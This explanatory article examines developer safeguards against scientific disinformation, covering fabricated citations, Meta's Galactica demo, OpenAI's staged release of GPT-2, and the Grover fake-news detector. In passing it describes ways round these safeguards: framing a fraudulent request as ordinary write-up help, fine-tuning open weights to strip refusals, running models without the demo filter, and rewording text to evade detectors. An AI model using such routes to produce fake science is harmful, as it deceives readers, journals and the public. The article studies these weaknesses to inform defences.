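# Safeguards against the use of text-generating models for scientific disinformation

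## Scientific disinformation and the points at which a developer can act

Scientific disinformation is false or fabricated content, presented as science, that people create or spread to deceive. The practice is far older than computers, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easier. On request, they write fluent scientific prose with methods, results and a reference list, whether or not any research was done. The companies and research groups that build these models can make it harder to produce a false paper with them, but several of the safeguards only work if the developer sets them up before release.

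### Disinformation and its neighbours

Disinformation differs from misinformation in that it is intended to deceive. A supplement seller who commissions a paper with made-up trial results to show to customers is producing disinformation, while a parent who believes and repeats the false claim that vaccines cause autism is spreading misinformation. The US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) defines misinformation more broadly, as any claim inconsistent with "the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time", whatever the speaker believes. It treats disinformation as the subset that people circulate knowing it to be false. The expert committee behind the report kept intent out of its main definition because researchers can seldom establish it, especially after many people have passed a claim on. Developers face the same difficulty, since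 they see a request but rarely the purpose behind it.

The words "at the time" also matter because scientific consensus can change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the consensus was that the virus spread through surfaces, but within months it had shifted to airborne transmission. A developer that had blocked every departure from the early consensus would have blocked text saying that the virus was airborne.

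A model can also produce a falsehood that nobody wanted. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, described such a case to a Chinese reporter, 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary, and it added a reference to a paper that did not exist. He checked the references because he knew that these systems make things up, but he missed the fake one, which a journal editor later queried. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), such references have the right format, suit their context and look almost exactly like real ones until somebody tries to find them.

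Research misconduct is a breach of professional rules. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) sets out the US definition for research funded by the Public Health Service, which covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but not honest error. Universities and journals often add related breaches of publication ethics. A postdoctoral researcher who alters measurements in a grant application commits misconduct, and so does one who plagiarises an accurate paragraph from a colleague, even though the second has made no false scientific claim. Unchecked chatbot references are harder to classify, because a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* quotes the new definition of "recklessly", which depends on "indifference to a known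 risk". An author who knows that chatbots invent references and pastes in a list without reading it might well meet that definition.

The same text, word for word, can fall under several of these headings. A researcher may fabricate a study to win promotion, or a paper mill (a business that sells authorship of manufactured papers) may produce the same study for a fee. A campaigner may later cite it to frighten people away from a vaccine.

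### How a language model writes, and who runs it

A language model is a neural network, a statistical system with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters on an enormous quantity of text until the network predicts well which word comes next. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. No part of this procedure checks whether a statement is true. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) note in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that such training rewards realism, so a model may be as likely to produce a false claim that many people believe as the true one. Developers have since added web search and training that rewards factual answers, which reduce errors without changing the basic mechanism.

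Invented references illustrate the mechanism. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, traced the sources of one whose details were each plausible but which described no real paper. It credited a language-processing method called REPE to Zhang, Chen and Zhao, and gave a conference and an identifier in that conference's correct format. REPE exists, but six other people published it, under a different title and at a different conference.

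Readers have long had some reason to treat expert prose as a sign of expertise, since producing it took years of training or the money to hire someone trained. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that most citizens have never before met a machine that can pass for an expert through its use of language. In *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, Malkoç (2026) proposes that clinical vocabulary and fabricated citations make medical claims seem credible, which leads people to accept them without weighing their content. This has not been tested experimentally, but it seems plausible, since people would have little reason to fake a reference list if it were wrong.

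The first round of training produces a base model, which only continues text. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of the prompt "What is 15 times 37?" A base model may reply with another multiplication question, because lists of exam questions are common in its training data. A second and much cheaper round, fine-tuning, teaches the model to follow instructions, and developers can also use it to teach the model to refuse some requests. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so it will continue a fraudulent paper if given the title and opening lines.

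The other distinction is who runs the model. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers and users reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can limit, log and stop their use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter them. BLOOM, a large model that a research collaboration released in July 2022, was an early example. Open release helps researchers who could not otherwise study or afford such systems. However, the developer cannot see what people do with downloaded copies or recall them, and a user with modest skill can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

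### From training data to reader

Goldstein and colleagues developed a framework that most later discussion of these safeguards resembles. Their report grew out of a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021. It concerns political propaganda, but the reasoning also applies to science. A propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output and an audience that will believe it. These needs correspond to four stages at which someone can intervene: model construction, model access, content dissemination and belief formation. The report rates every measure on technical feasibility, social feasibility, downside risk and likely impact, and finds none that does well on all four and solves the problem by itself. Its description of model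 capabilities is out of date, since the best models in 2022 lost coherence over long passages and stopped at about 1,500 words.

Suppose, then, that someone wants a paper reporting that a herbal extract shrinks tumours, with an invented clinical trial to prove it.

A developer can first act when choosing the training data, by leaving out retracted papers and known paper-mill products. This should make the model less likely to repeat their claims. But training on sound papers, as Meta did with its 2022 science model Galactica, also teaches a model what a sound paper looks like. Goldstein and colleagues note that successful propaganda usually builds on a kernel of truth, so a more accurate model may be more useful to a deceiver, such as a fraudster who wants a paper on a herbal extract to be correct in everything except the results.

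Next, a developer can train the model to refuse. The model can learn, for example, to decline a request for a fake cancer trial when the user describes the trial as fake. But the user can just as easily paste in a table of invented numbers and ask for help with the write-up, a request that looks like the ones honest researchers make every day.

How a developer releases a model determines how much control it keeps over the model's use. If it hosts the model, it can ask users to state their purpose, admit only known institutions, or cap the volume of text per account. OpenAI initially asked users of its programming interface to state their purpose, but later replaced this with a faster, more automated sign-up. Goldstein and colleagues observe that commercial pressure favors such changes because laborious reviews drive customers away. Volume caps do little to stop a campaign that needs only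 one good paper, though they hamper campaigns that need thousands of posts.

While the model is in use, a filter (a separate program that screens prompts or outputs) can block some of what the model's refusals miss. The developer can also watermark the output with a statistical pattern that a matching detector can find. This helps only if a journal or platform runs the detector and the fraudster has not reworded the text or used an unmarked model. Terms of use forbid deception and give the developer grounds to close an account. The equivalent for an open-weight model is a licence, which the developer can enforce only after finding out who broke it. Usage monitoring of a hosted model can reveal patterns across an account's requests, such as write-ups of forty cancer trials in a week.

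After that, the paper goes to a preprint server or a journal, then perhaps to social media, and other people have to stop it. A developer that has kept records can still help by telling a platform whether a suspect text came from its model.

How much such obstacles achieve depends partly on cost, and Goldstein and colleagues offer a small calculation. Let w be a worker's hourly wage, H the number of texts the worker can write in an hour, R the number of machine-written texts the worker can check in an hour, c the cost of generating one text, and p the share of generated texts that are usable. A usable text costs w/H by hand and (c + w/R)/p by machine. When c is close to zero, the machine is cheaper whenever

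R/H > 1/p.

If one output in five is usable, checking has to be more than five times as fast as writing for the model to be worth using. Most protections on a hosted model work by lowering p or raising c. For short posts, that may be enough to deter use. A scientific paper takes a person weeks to write and perhaps a few hours to check for plausibility, so R/H, the ratio of checking speed to writing speed, could easily be thirty or more. A model that refused nine such requests in ten would then still save the fraudster most of the work. The saving is larger than the formula implies, because a refusal takes only seconds to read. The fraudster can also move to another developer's model. Goldstein and colleagues therefore treat access limits as a collective action problem, since the limits work if enough developers adopt them, but each developer gains by being laxer than the rest.

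### How much there is

Nobody has a good count of scientific disinformation, because nobody can observe intent across millions of papers. Invented references are easier to count, because it is possible to check whether a cited work exists.

Topaz and four colleagues published the best-known count of fabricated references as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined about 2.5 million papers, dated January 2023 to mid-February 2026, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, a news release from a co-author's institution, reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references checked. 林 reports that the rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. An affected paper often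 has more than one. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) counts affected papers instead, and gives one in 2,828 for 2023, one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026.

The rise became steep in mid-2024, about when papers drafted with chatbots would have been getting through peer review, but it does not prove cause or intent. Practical Neurology, a medical trade publication, notes that the letter leaves open whether the explanation is paper mills, deliberate misconduct or uncritical use of AI. It adds that the team estimated how many of the flagged references were fake but not how many fakes the system missed. A paper with sound findings can also contain a fabricated reference, and a careful fraudster will cite only real work.

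Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found much larger numbers with a different method. They tried to match 111 million references, from 2.5 million papers in four archives, to known works. The unmatched share held roughly steady until late 2022 and then climbed, and they attribute the excess over the old level to language models. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. For PubMed Central, their rate in August 2025 was 0.27% of references. The Topaz figure for early 2026 is nearly twenty times lower, at roughly 0.015% when spread over the 39 or so references checked per paper. Some of the gap probably arises because the Topaz team excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, as HealthDay (2026) reports, and a paper that does not exist has no identifier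 of its own. Some may come from Zhao and colleagues' method, which attributes the whole increase to language models.

All such numbers should be treated with caution. İlter first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced, but after rechecking the papers' source files found only 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The original program had garbled citations when reading them from PDF files. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with earlier years guards against a constant error of that kind, so the upward trend looks much more reliable than any particular level.

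Carelessness probably explains most invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that in PubMed Central the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) grew by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with half or more grew by only 0.018 points. Authors who accept a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up would produce that pattern. Topaz described a less innocent-looking cluster of eleven papers, published in one journal within a year, in which the same two names recurred among the authors and 15 invented references appeared across unrelated fields.

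The later checkpoints caught little of this, so a developer cannot rely heavily on journals to stop what its own protections miss. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. Of the invented references in a set of biology preprints, 85.3% remained in the journal version. At the time of the Topaz audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

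The clearest documented case of AI-written text misleading the public about science dates from spring 2025. The paper "A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO2-Global Warming Hypothesis" rejected the evidence that humans are warming the climate, and its lead author was supposedly Grok 3, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Climate contrarians promoted it as the first peer-reviewed climate research led by an AI, according to an Agence France-Presse report published by Tuoi Tre News as *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial* (2025). According to the version published by CEDMO, a Central European fact-checking hub, the paper gathered more than a million views on X after a blog post by Robert Malone, a prominent COVID-19 contrarian.

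The AI-authored climate paper was promoted as neutral because a machine had supposedly weighed the evidence without human bias. Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?* cites experts who replied that the argument rested on data the human co-authors had fed to the chatbot. The fact-checkers at Science Feedback added that no credible journal accepts an AI as an author, since a program cannot take responsibility for a paper. It is unknown whether the co-authors believed their own argument, so the paper is certainly misinformation but only possibly disinformation. xAI would also have had difficulty stopping it with a refusal or filter, because scientists ordinarily make requests to reassess a body of evidence critically.

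## Galactica, 2022: a scientific text generator released with warnings

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a family of five language models for scientific work, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Meta published the parameters for anyone to download and opened a public online demo. Visitors could type in a title or a question and get a literature review, an encyclopedia entry or a set of lecture notes. Meta closed the demo two days later, after scientists showed how readily it produced false science, but left the parameters online.

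As precautions, Meta had selected the training data, posted warnings, attached a non-commercial licence and blocked some queries in the demo. These measures mostly addressed errors and offensive text and did little to hinder someone who wanted to generate a false paper.

### How Galactica wrote and cited

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented Galactica as a remedy for information overload. Search engines find papers, but people still have to combine their findings. The team hoped that a model trained on the literature could do some of this work, for instance by writing reviews, and they used Galactica to help with their paper's abstract and conclusion.

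The training data contained 106 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 83% of them from scientific papers. The corpus included 48 million papers, about 40 million of them as abstracts only. The rest was mostly computer code, textbooks, Wikipedia and databases of chemicals and proteins, with a small selection of web pages. The team also included exercises, such as exam questions with answers, which made the model better at answering questions. They did not train it to refuse questions, so Galactica had no more built-in protection against misuse than a base model.

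The team put markers around every reference in the training text, so the model learned to supply the title and first author of the paper a sentence would normally cite. Given passages from real papers, the 120-billion-parameter model predicted the right reference 36.6% of the time, against 8.2% for the best search tool in the comparison. But the model generated each title word by word, so it could also produce the title of a paper that didn't exist.

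How often Galactica invented references depended on how well known the paper was. The team asked a 6.7-billion-parameter version for the papers that had introduced various machine-learning methods. When the right paper was mentioned only once in the training data, the model invented 54.5% of its references and got 13.8% right. When the paper was mentioned 500 times or more, the model invented none. It would therefore have given many fake references to an honest researcher in a small field but mostly real ones to a fraudster writing on a heavily studied subject.

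The demo probably made matters worse. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Ross Taylor, the project's leader, told Lambert that the team had raised the demo's temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often when it is increased. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate.

### The withdrawal

Within hours, visitors found that the demo would write about almost anything. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) describes an encyclopedia entry the demo wrote on request about a fictional research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass". Vice reported that some references attached real scientists' names to papers that did not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked the demo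 about subjects he knew well and reported that every answer "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative".

Meta took the demo down on the morning of Thursday 17 November. It had been online since Tuesday, a span variously reported as two or three days.

The explanations for the decision differ more than the reported dates. In Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attributed it to the team's distress at "the vitriol on Twitter". A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company had wanted to make sure people "were not misled into using it". Taylor hinted to Lambert that there were other reasons, which he was not sure he could discuss.

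Meta kept the weights available so that researchers could study the model and reproduce the paper's results. It could do little about the copies people had already downloaded, but it could have stopped offering new ones. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, still offered the largest version in July 2026 and showed 701 downloads in the previous month.

So the withdrawal protected people who might have trusted the demo by mistake, but a fraudster with some technical skill could still run the model without the website. The largest version needed an expensive server, but the team had deliberately kept it small enough to run on a single one, and the smaller versions needed much less hardware.

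### Four protections against a determined user

Data curation was the most ambitious of Meta's protections. A model trained on unfiltered web text may repeat the misinformation in it, so Taylor and colleagues wanted to know whether a curated corpus could produce a good model. They filtered one large source, the Semantic Scholar collection, especially heavily, dropping papers in languages other than English and papers from journals whose articles averaged, by their rough calculation, less than one citation each.

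Citation counts measure attention and are a poor guide to whether a paper is true. The 1998 paper that started the scare over vaccines and autism appeared in *The Lancet*, one of the most cited medical journals in the world, so a filter of this kind would have let it through. The team describes no step for removing retracted papers or those produced by paper mills.

Sound papers also help a model write convincing fakes, so even a perfect corpus would not have removed that risk. Galactica reproduced 68.2% of a set of well-known equations correctly, compared with 49.0% for the then-current version of GPT-3. This improvement helps students, but also anyone trying to get a fake physics paper past a reviewer.

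Galactica's website warned that there were "no guarantees for truthful or reliable output", even from a model trained on high-quality data, and advised visitors to verify what they read. The model card, an information sheet published with the model's weights, also cautioned against using Galactica in finished products without safeguards. The card, Meta AI's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, described the model as "often prone to hallucination" and added that a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent this.

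Such a warning can help an honest user if the rest of the page does not contradict it. LeCun had advertised that Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". When he objected that people were judging the model by quick trials it was never meant for, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that the home page should then not invite visitors to submit a title for an encyclopedia entry. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that reported the exchange, argued that a section on limitations cannot make up for overclaiming. A warning cannot inform a dishonest user, who already knows that the text is false, and the people who later read the fake paper never see it.

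Galactica's licence, Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0, allowed people to share and adapt the model for non-commercial purposes. In principle, this barred paper mills from selling text the model wrote, but Meta could enforce the restriction only against mills it could identify. The licence did not bar a campaigner from giving away false vaccine studies, because that use was non-commercial and the licence had no clause against deception.

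That leaves the blocked queries, the only one of the four that actually stopped the demo from producing text.

### What the filter removed

Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that the demo returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", all large subjects of research, as Vice reported. The demo accepted a request for the benefits of eating glass.

The filter seems to have targeted offensive content. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 399* describes the blocked queries as ones about topics and groups likely to produce harmful or offensive text. Taylor later conceded to Lambert that the filter had false positives, because a word can be offensive in one context and ordinary in another, and that these had caused their own backlash.

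The filter also missed some content it was presumably meant to block. Gizmodo reports that a request about linguistic prejudice produced the claim that Black people "don't have a language of their own". A word list can detect a subject, but it cannot distinguish an accurate paragraph about that subject from a slander, let alone a real clinical trial from an invented one. Because the filter was part of the website, anyone who downloaded the model could run it without the filter.

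Data curation had also narrowed the model's range, though less visibly. Citing concerns about quality, Taylor and colleagues excluded Semantic Scholar papers from nine fields: psychology, business, art, economics, geography, history, political science, philosophy and sociology. They also excluded journals with words such as "law" or "religion" in their names. They expected to relax some of these limits later. On a set of sociology exam questions, Galactica scored 72.6%, against 91.0% for Chinchilla, a smaller general-purpose model from DeepMind, and the team attributed gaps of this kind to the corpus. Galactica would have served someone studying racism poorly, both because it was trained on less of the relevant literature and because a filter would have blocked the question.

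### What Meta tested before release

All of the paper's safety tests are in its section on toxicity and bias, and two of them measure stereotyping. CrowS-Pairs uses 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in how strongly they stereotype a group. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so an unbiased model would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5%, better than GPT-3 at 67.2% and OPT, Meta's own general model, at 69.5%. Galactica also did better on StereoSet, a similar test.

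To measure toxicity, the team had the model continue 5,000 opening phrases 25 times each and scored the results with an automatic classifier. Galactica was much less toxic than the models it was compared with. However, each continuation was only 20 tokens, or roughly fifteen words, which is long enough for an insult but hardly long enough for a false scientific argument.

The closest thing to a test of false science was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects, many of them chosen because people often get them wrong. In the version Meta used, the model has to pick the true answer from a list. The results were poor all round:

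| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 19% |
| OPT, 175 billion | 21% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 19% |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 24% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 26% |

Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad data could not be the only reason language models do badly on this test, since their corpus was curated and the score was still low. Cleaning up the data will therefore not, by itself, make a model truthful, and the model card included roughly the same warning to users about hallucination. The evidence is only suggestive, because some of the questions concern law or finance, which a scientific corpus covers relatively little, so part of the low score may reflect missing subjects.

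For disinformation, the more serious limitation is that TruthfulQA measures whether a model answers truthfully when the user wants the truth, whereas a fraudster wants convincing falsehoods. A model could answer all 817 questions correctly and still write the article on crushed glass when given its title, and any medical knowledge it had might make the article more convincing.

None of Meta's published tests measured how readily Galactica would write deceptive science on request. The team could easily have drawn up a hundred false health claims, asked for an article supporting each, and counted how many came out complete and plausible. The count would probably have been high, because nobody had trained the model to refuse. Researchers ran similar tests on chatbots in later years, but the public tested Galactica informally in the first few hours after its release.

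### The dispute over the release

Beyond the errors, Black feared "an era of deep scientific fakes", in which text with the statistical patterns of science writing would be hard to tell from the real thing. "Grammatical science writing is not the same as doing science," he wrote. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, called Galactica "a random bullshit generator". He objected largely to how Meta had presented it, as a source of facts when it worked more like autocomplete.

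Both worried mainly that readers would be misled, whatever the writer intended. Others were concerned about fraud. Simon Greenhill, another academic, called the model "a great service to paper mills", and an article in The Conversation warned that bad actors could mass-produce fake papers at a time when peer reviewers were already short of time.

LeCun answered that people had been predicting the misuse of language models for some time and that it had largely not happened. The examples in circulation supported him, since they came from critics' experiments and not from actual frauds. Galactica was also a clumsy tool for fraud. It could handle only 2,048 tokens at once, including the prompt, so a full paper would have had to be generated in pieces. But neither side had much data on deliberate misuse. The absence of known cases was weak evidence in 2022, because successful scientific fraud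 is hard to observe and few people outside the field had yet used a capable model. The sharp rise in invented references came later, with chatbots, and carelessness probably explains most of it.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, took a middle position. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Ng (2022) praised the research and deplored the abuse aimed at the researchers, but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo went public. He suggested trials with limited access, a form of the staged release OpenAI tried with GPT-2 in 2019. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University also thought Meta should have done serious user studies first.

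Ng's proposal looks better than either of the two positions it falls between. Visitors found the crushed-glass problem within hours, so a few dozen outside testers would very likely have found it too. It is less clear whether Meta would have acted on the finding, because the team already knew that the model made things up and had said so on the website. A trial would have changed the outcome only if Meta had been willing to withhold the weights as well as the demo.

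Ng also thought that a more trusted company would have faced less criticism, and gave the example of Stability AI, which had recently released an image generator with few safeguards and drawn little criticism. ChatGPT's reception partly supports his view. VentureBeat points out that ChatGPT, like Galactica, produced confident falsehoods, which OpenAI admitted at launch, and still became one of the fastest-growing services ever. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline some requests and kept its weights private.

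Taylor gave his own account in a first-anniversary statement preserved by Willison (2023). He wrote that the team of eight was "overstretched" and lost sight of the obvious when it released a "demo of a base model without checks". The demo did have its word filter, so he presumably meant checks on how the model behaved. He said the team wanted to learn what scientists would ask, partly to gather material for further training, and assumed that visitors, who would see four disclaimers about hallucination, would act in good faith. He conceded that the team "should have known better".

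He sounded less contrite in the later interview with Lambert, where he called the criticism "obviously overblown" and described the demo as a calculated risk by a small group trying to move faster than OpenAI. He also doubted that a better model, or more training from human feedback, would have saved the demo, given Meta's reputation at the time. He may be right about the reception, but that is a separate question from whether refusal training would have made fake articles harder to get. The assumption of good faith is also hard to defend for a tool that anyone could use anonymously.

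### Retrieval and its limits

Retrieval is a partial remedy for invented references. A program first searches a database of papers for relevant passages and passes them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. The program can copy each reference straight from the database, so the model no longer has to compose titles from memory. Taylor and colleagues, who developed Galactica, acknowledged a strong case for retrieval but wanted to see how far a model could get on its parameters alone. Later scientific assistants generally use retrieval.

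Retrieval reduces invented citations but does not guarantee accurate ones. The model can still misreport a paper's findings, or add a reference of its own if the program allows it. In a side experiment in the Galactica paper, the team trained a second 6.7-billion-parameter model to cite papers by a code instead of a title. For the most obscure methods, the share of invented references fell from 54.5% to 3.5%. The share of correct ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.8%, because the model now nearly always cited a real but wrong paper. A good search engine should do much better, since it compares the question with the text of the papers, but the reader still has to check that each source supports the sentence it is attached to.

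Retrieval mostly makes the model more useful to a fraudster. In the earlier example of a paper on a herbal extract that supposedly shrinks tumours, the search supplies genuine studies of the plant's chemistry and of tumour growth, and the user supplies the results of a trial that never took place. No paper in the database contradicts those results, because nobody else knows of the supposed trial. The reference list would pass the kind of audit that found thousands of fabricated references in PubMed Central, since every work on it exists. In the cost calculation by Goldstein and colleagues, retrieval raises p, the share of outputs that are good enough to use, which makes the model more attractive to a deceiver.

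A developer could also have a hosted assistant compare the user's claim with the retrieved papers. If they contradict the claim, the assistant could decline to argue for it or always cite the contrary evidence. This could work for claims about eating glass or about vaccines and autism, where there is plenty of evidence to find. It would do little against a newly invented result, and a user who runs an open-weight model can leave out the search.

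## GPT-2 and its successors: limiting who gets access

Three years before Galactica, OpenAI had tried a more cautious release. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages. It released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared the model could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, and produce spam and fake or abusive social media posts.

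The list did not include fake science, and GPT-2 would have been a poor tool for producing it. OpenAI reported that the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones. The case is still useful because OpenAI published an account of how it used the delay.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI settled on a procedure only in May 2019, after the announcement. Under this procedure, which it called staged release, a developer publishes increasingly large versions of a model and studies the effects of each before releasing the next. OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

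OpenAI also shared the larger versions early with four universities and institutes. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detection, and the University of Oregon on bias. OpenAI published large samples of text generated by all four sizes so that outsiders could build detectors without having the models.

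Readers found the text fairly convincing. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group in the Cornell research judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, the credibility scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. That was sensible in itself, but the larger increase had come with the 774-million version, which was already public.

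Detection went less well. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or better. Such high accuracy is needed because most texts are genuine. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 papers, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time for both machine-written and genuine papers. It would flag 95 machine-written papers and 495 genuine ones. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about ten.

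OpenAI saw "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no actual cases. The Middlebury team showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. As with Galactica, the absence of known cases proved little, especially since the full model was not yet public.

OpenAI continued the staged release despite these findings. In August it released the 774-million-parameter version, and said in the same post that the credibility results had made it more cautious. In November it published the full model, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release, although the detection problem remained unsolved. It had said that malicious use or a partner's findings could change the plan, but had not specified how much of either would be enough.

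### The dispute over the delay

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, set out arguments for and against limiting access the day after the announcement. One argument for it was the custom in computer security of warning the people affected by a flaw before publishing the details. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he expected other groups to need at least a couple of months to rebuild the model, leaving some time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford, likewise describes staged release as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

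Howard, however, estimated that rebuilding the model would cost about $50,000 in computing, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay that, but a small research group could not, so the delay might shut out defenders and barely slow the most dangerous attackers. Dynamically Typed's *Should OpenAI open-source their impressive new language model?* summarises the argument of another critic, Hugh Zhang, that Photoshop did limited damage because everyone knows that anyone can alter a picture, and that open release would teach people the same about text. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been easier to make, and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

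Howard's cost estimate was about right. Two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version and published it while OpenAI was still withholding the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000 and reported results similar to GPT-2's on most tests. But replicating GPT-2 was not quite something anyone could do. Connor Leahy, who also trained a model of that size, conceded in *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than GPT-2.

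By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. Some, including the company Hugging Face, had deliberately followed OpenAI's example. So the restraint lasted roughly six months, longer than Howard's minimum.

Others thought from the start that the danger was exaggerated. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. In hindsight GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous, but OpenAI had admitted it was unsure, and outside researchers had to wait only a few more months for the largest version. The delay seems to have been a reasonable precaution that protected the public less than the announcement implied.

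### Grover, and the argument for publishing generators

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that keeping a generator private could make the public less safe. The researchers' model, Grover, had the same design as GPT-2 and wrote news articles from a date, the name of a news site and a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". Paid workers rated Grover's versions of propaganda stories as more trustworthy than the originals from real websites, with averages of 2.42 and 2.19 on a three-point scale.

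The team then trained several detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and a supply of real news. A detector had to decide whether a person or a machine had written an article, so guessing would be right half the time. Zellers and colleagues summarise the result as 92% for Grover itself against 73% for the best alternative. Their detailed results for text from the largest Grover put the best alternative a little lower:

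| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, a Google model for analysing text | about 340 million | 68.0% |

More than half of Grover's lead came from its larger size, because the team tested no rival above 355 million parameters. At equal size, Grover still had a substantial lead of about nine points.

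The team attributes this to how a model picks words. Grover chose each word only from the most likely candidates, which together made up a share *p* of the probability. People sometimes use less likely words. The chance that a person writes *n* words that all fall within the most likely group is *pⁿ*, or about one in 700 million for *p* = 0.96 and *n* = 500. A detector can exploit this difference if it has a good estimate of which words the generator would have excluded, and a copy of the generator provides the best estimate.

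Zellers and colleagues concluded that if developers keep generators private, "there will be little recourse against adversarial attacks". Yet one of their experiments supports releasing models in stages. When the detector had only a few dozen to a few hundred articles from the largest Grover, its accuracy stayed near 50%. Adding articles from the 355-million-parameter version raised it to about 78%, so publishing a smaller model first would have given defenders much of the benefit.

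Publishing a detector also helps forgers, who can revise their text until it passes. OpenAI acknowledged this risk when it released its own detector. A more basic weakness against scientific disinformation is that these detectors identify machine-written text whether it is true or false. Zellers and colleagues noted that their detectors relied more on patterns in the wording than on evidence. A machine-written news story was suspicious in itself in 2019, but a machine-polished paper today may come from an honest scientist who writes English as a second language.

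### From withheld weights to user accounts

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in June 2020 but hosted the model itself, so it could control access by account. The company began with a small group of users, reviewed what they planned to build, and limited how much text each could generate and how fast. Outside researchers could still test the model if OpenAI admitted them. The Middlebury team tested it through an academic access programme, and warned in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) that extremists would probably need little experimentation to exploit an unprotected model.

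Hosting a model before publishing its weights protects the public only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI, which makes image generators, hosted Stable Diffusion before publishing it, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

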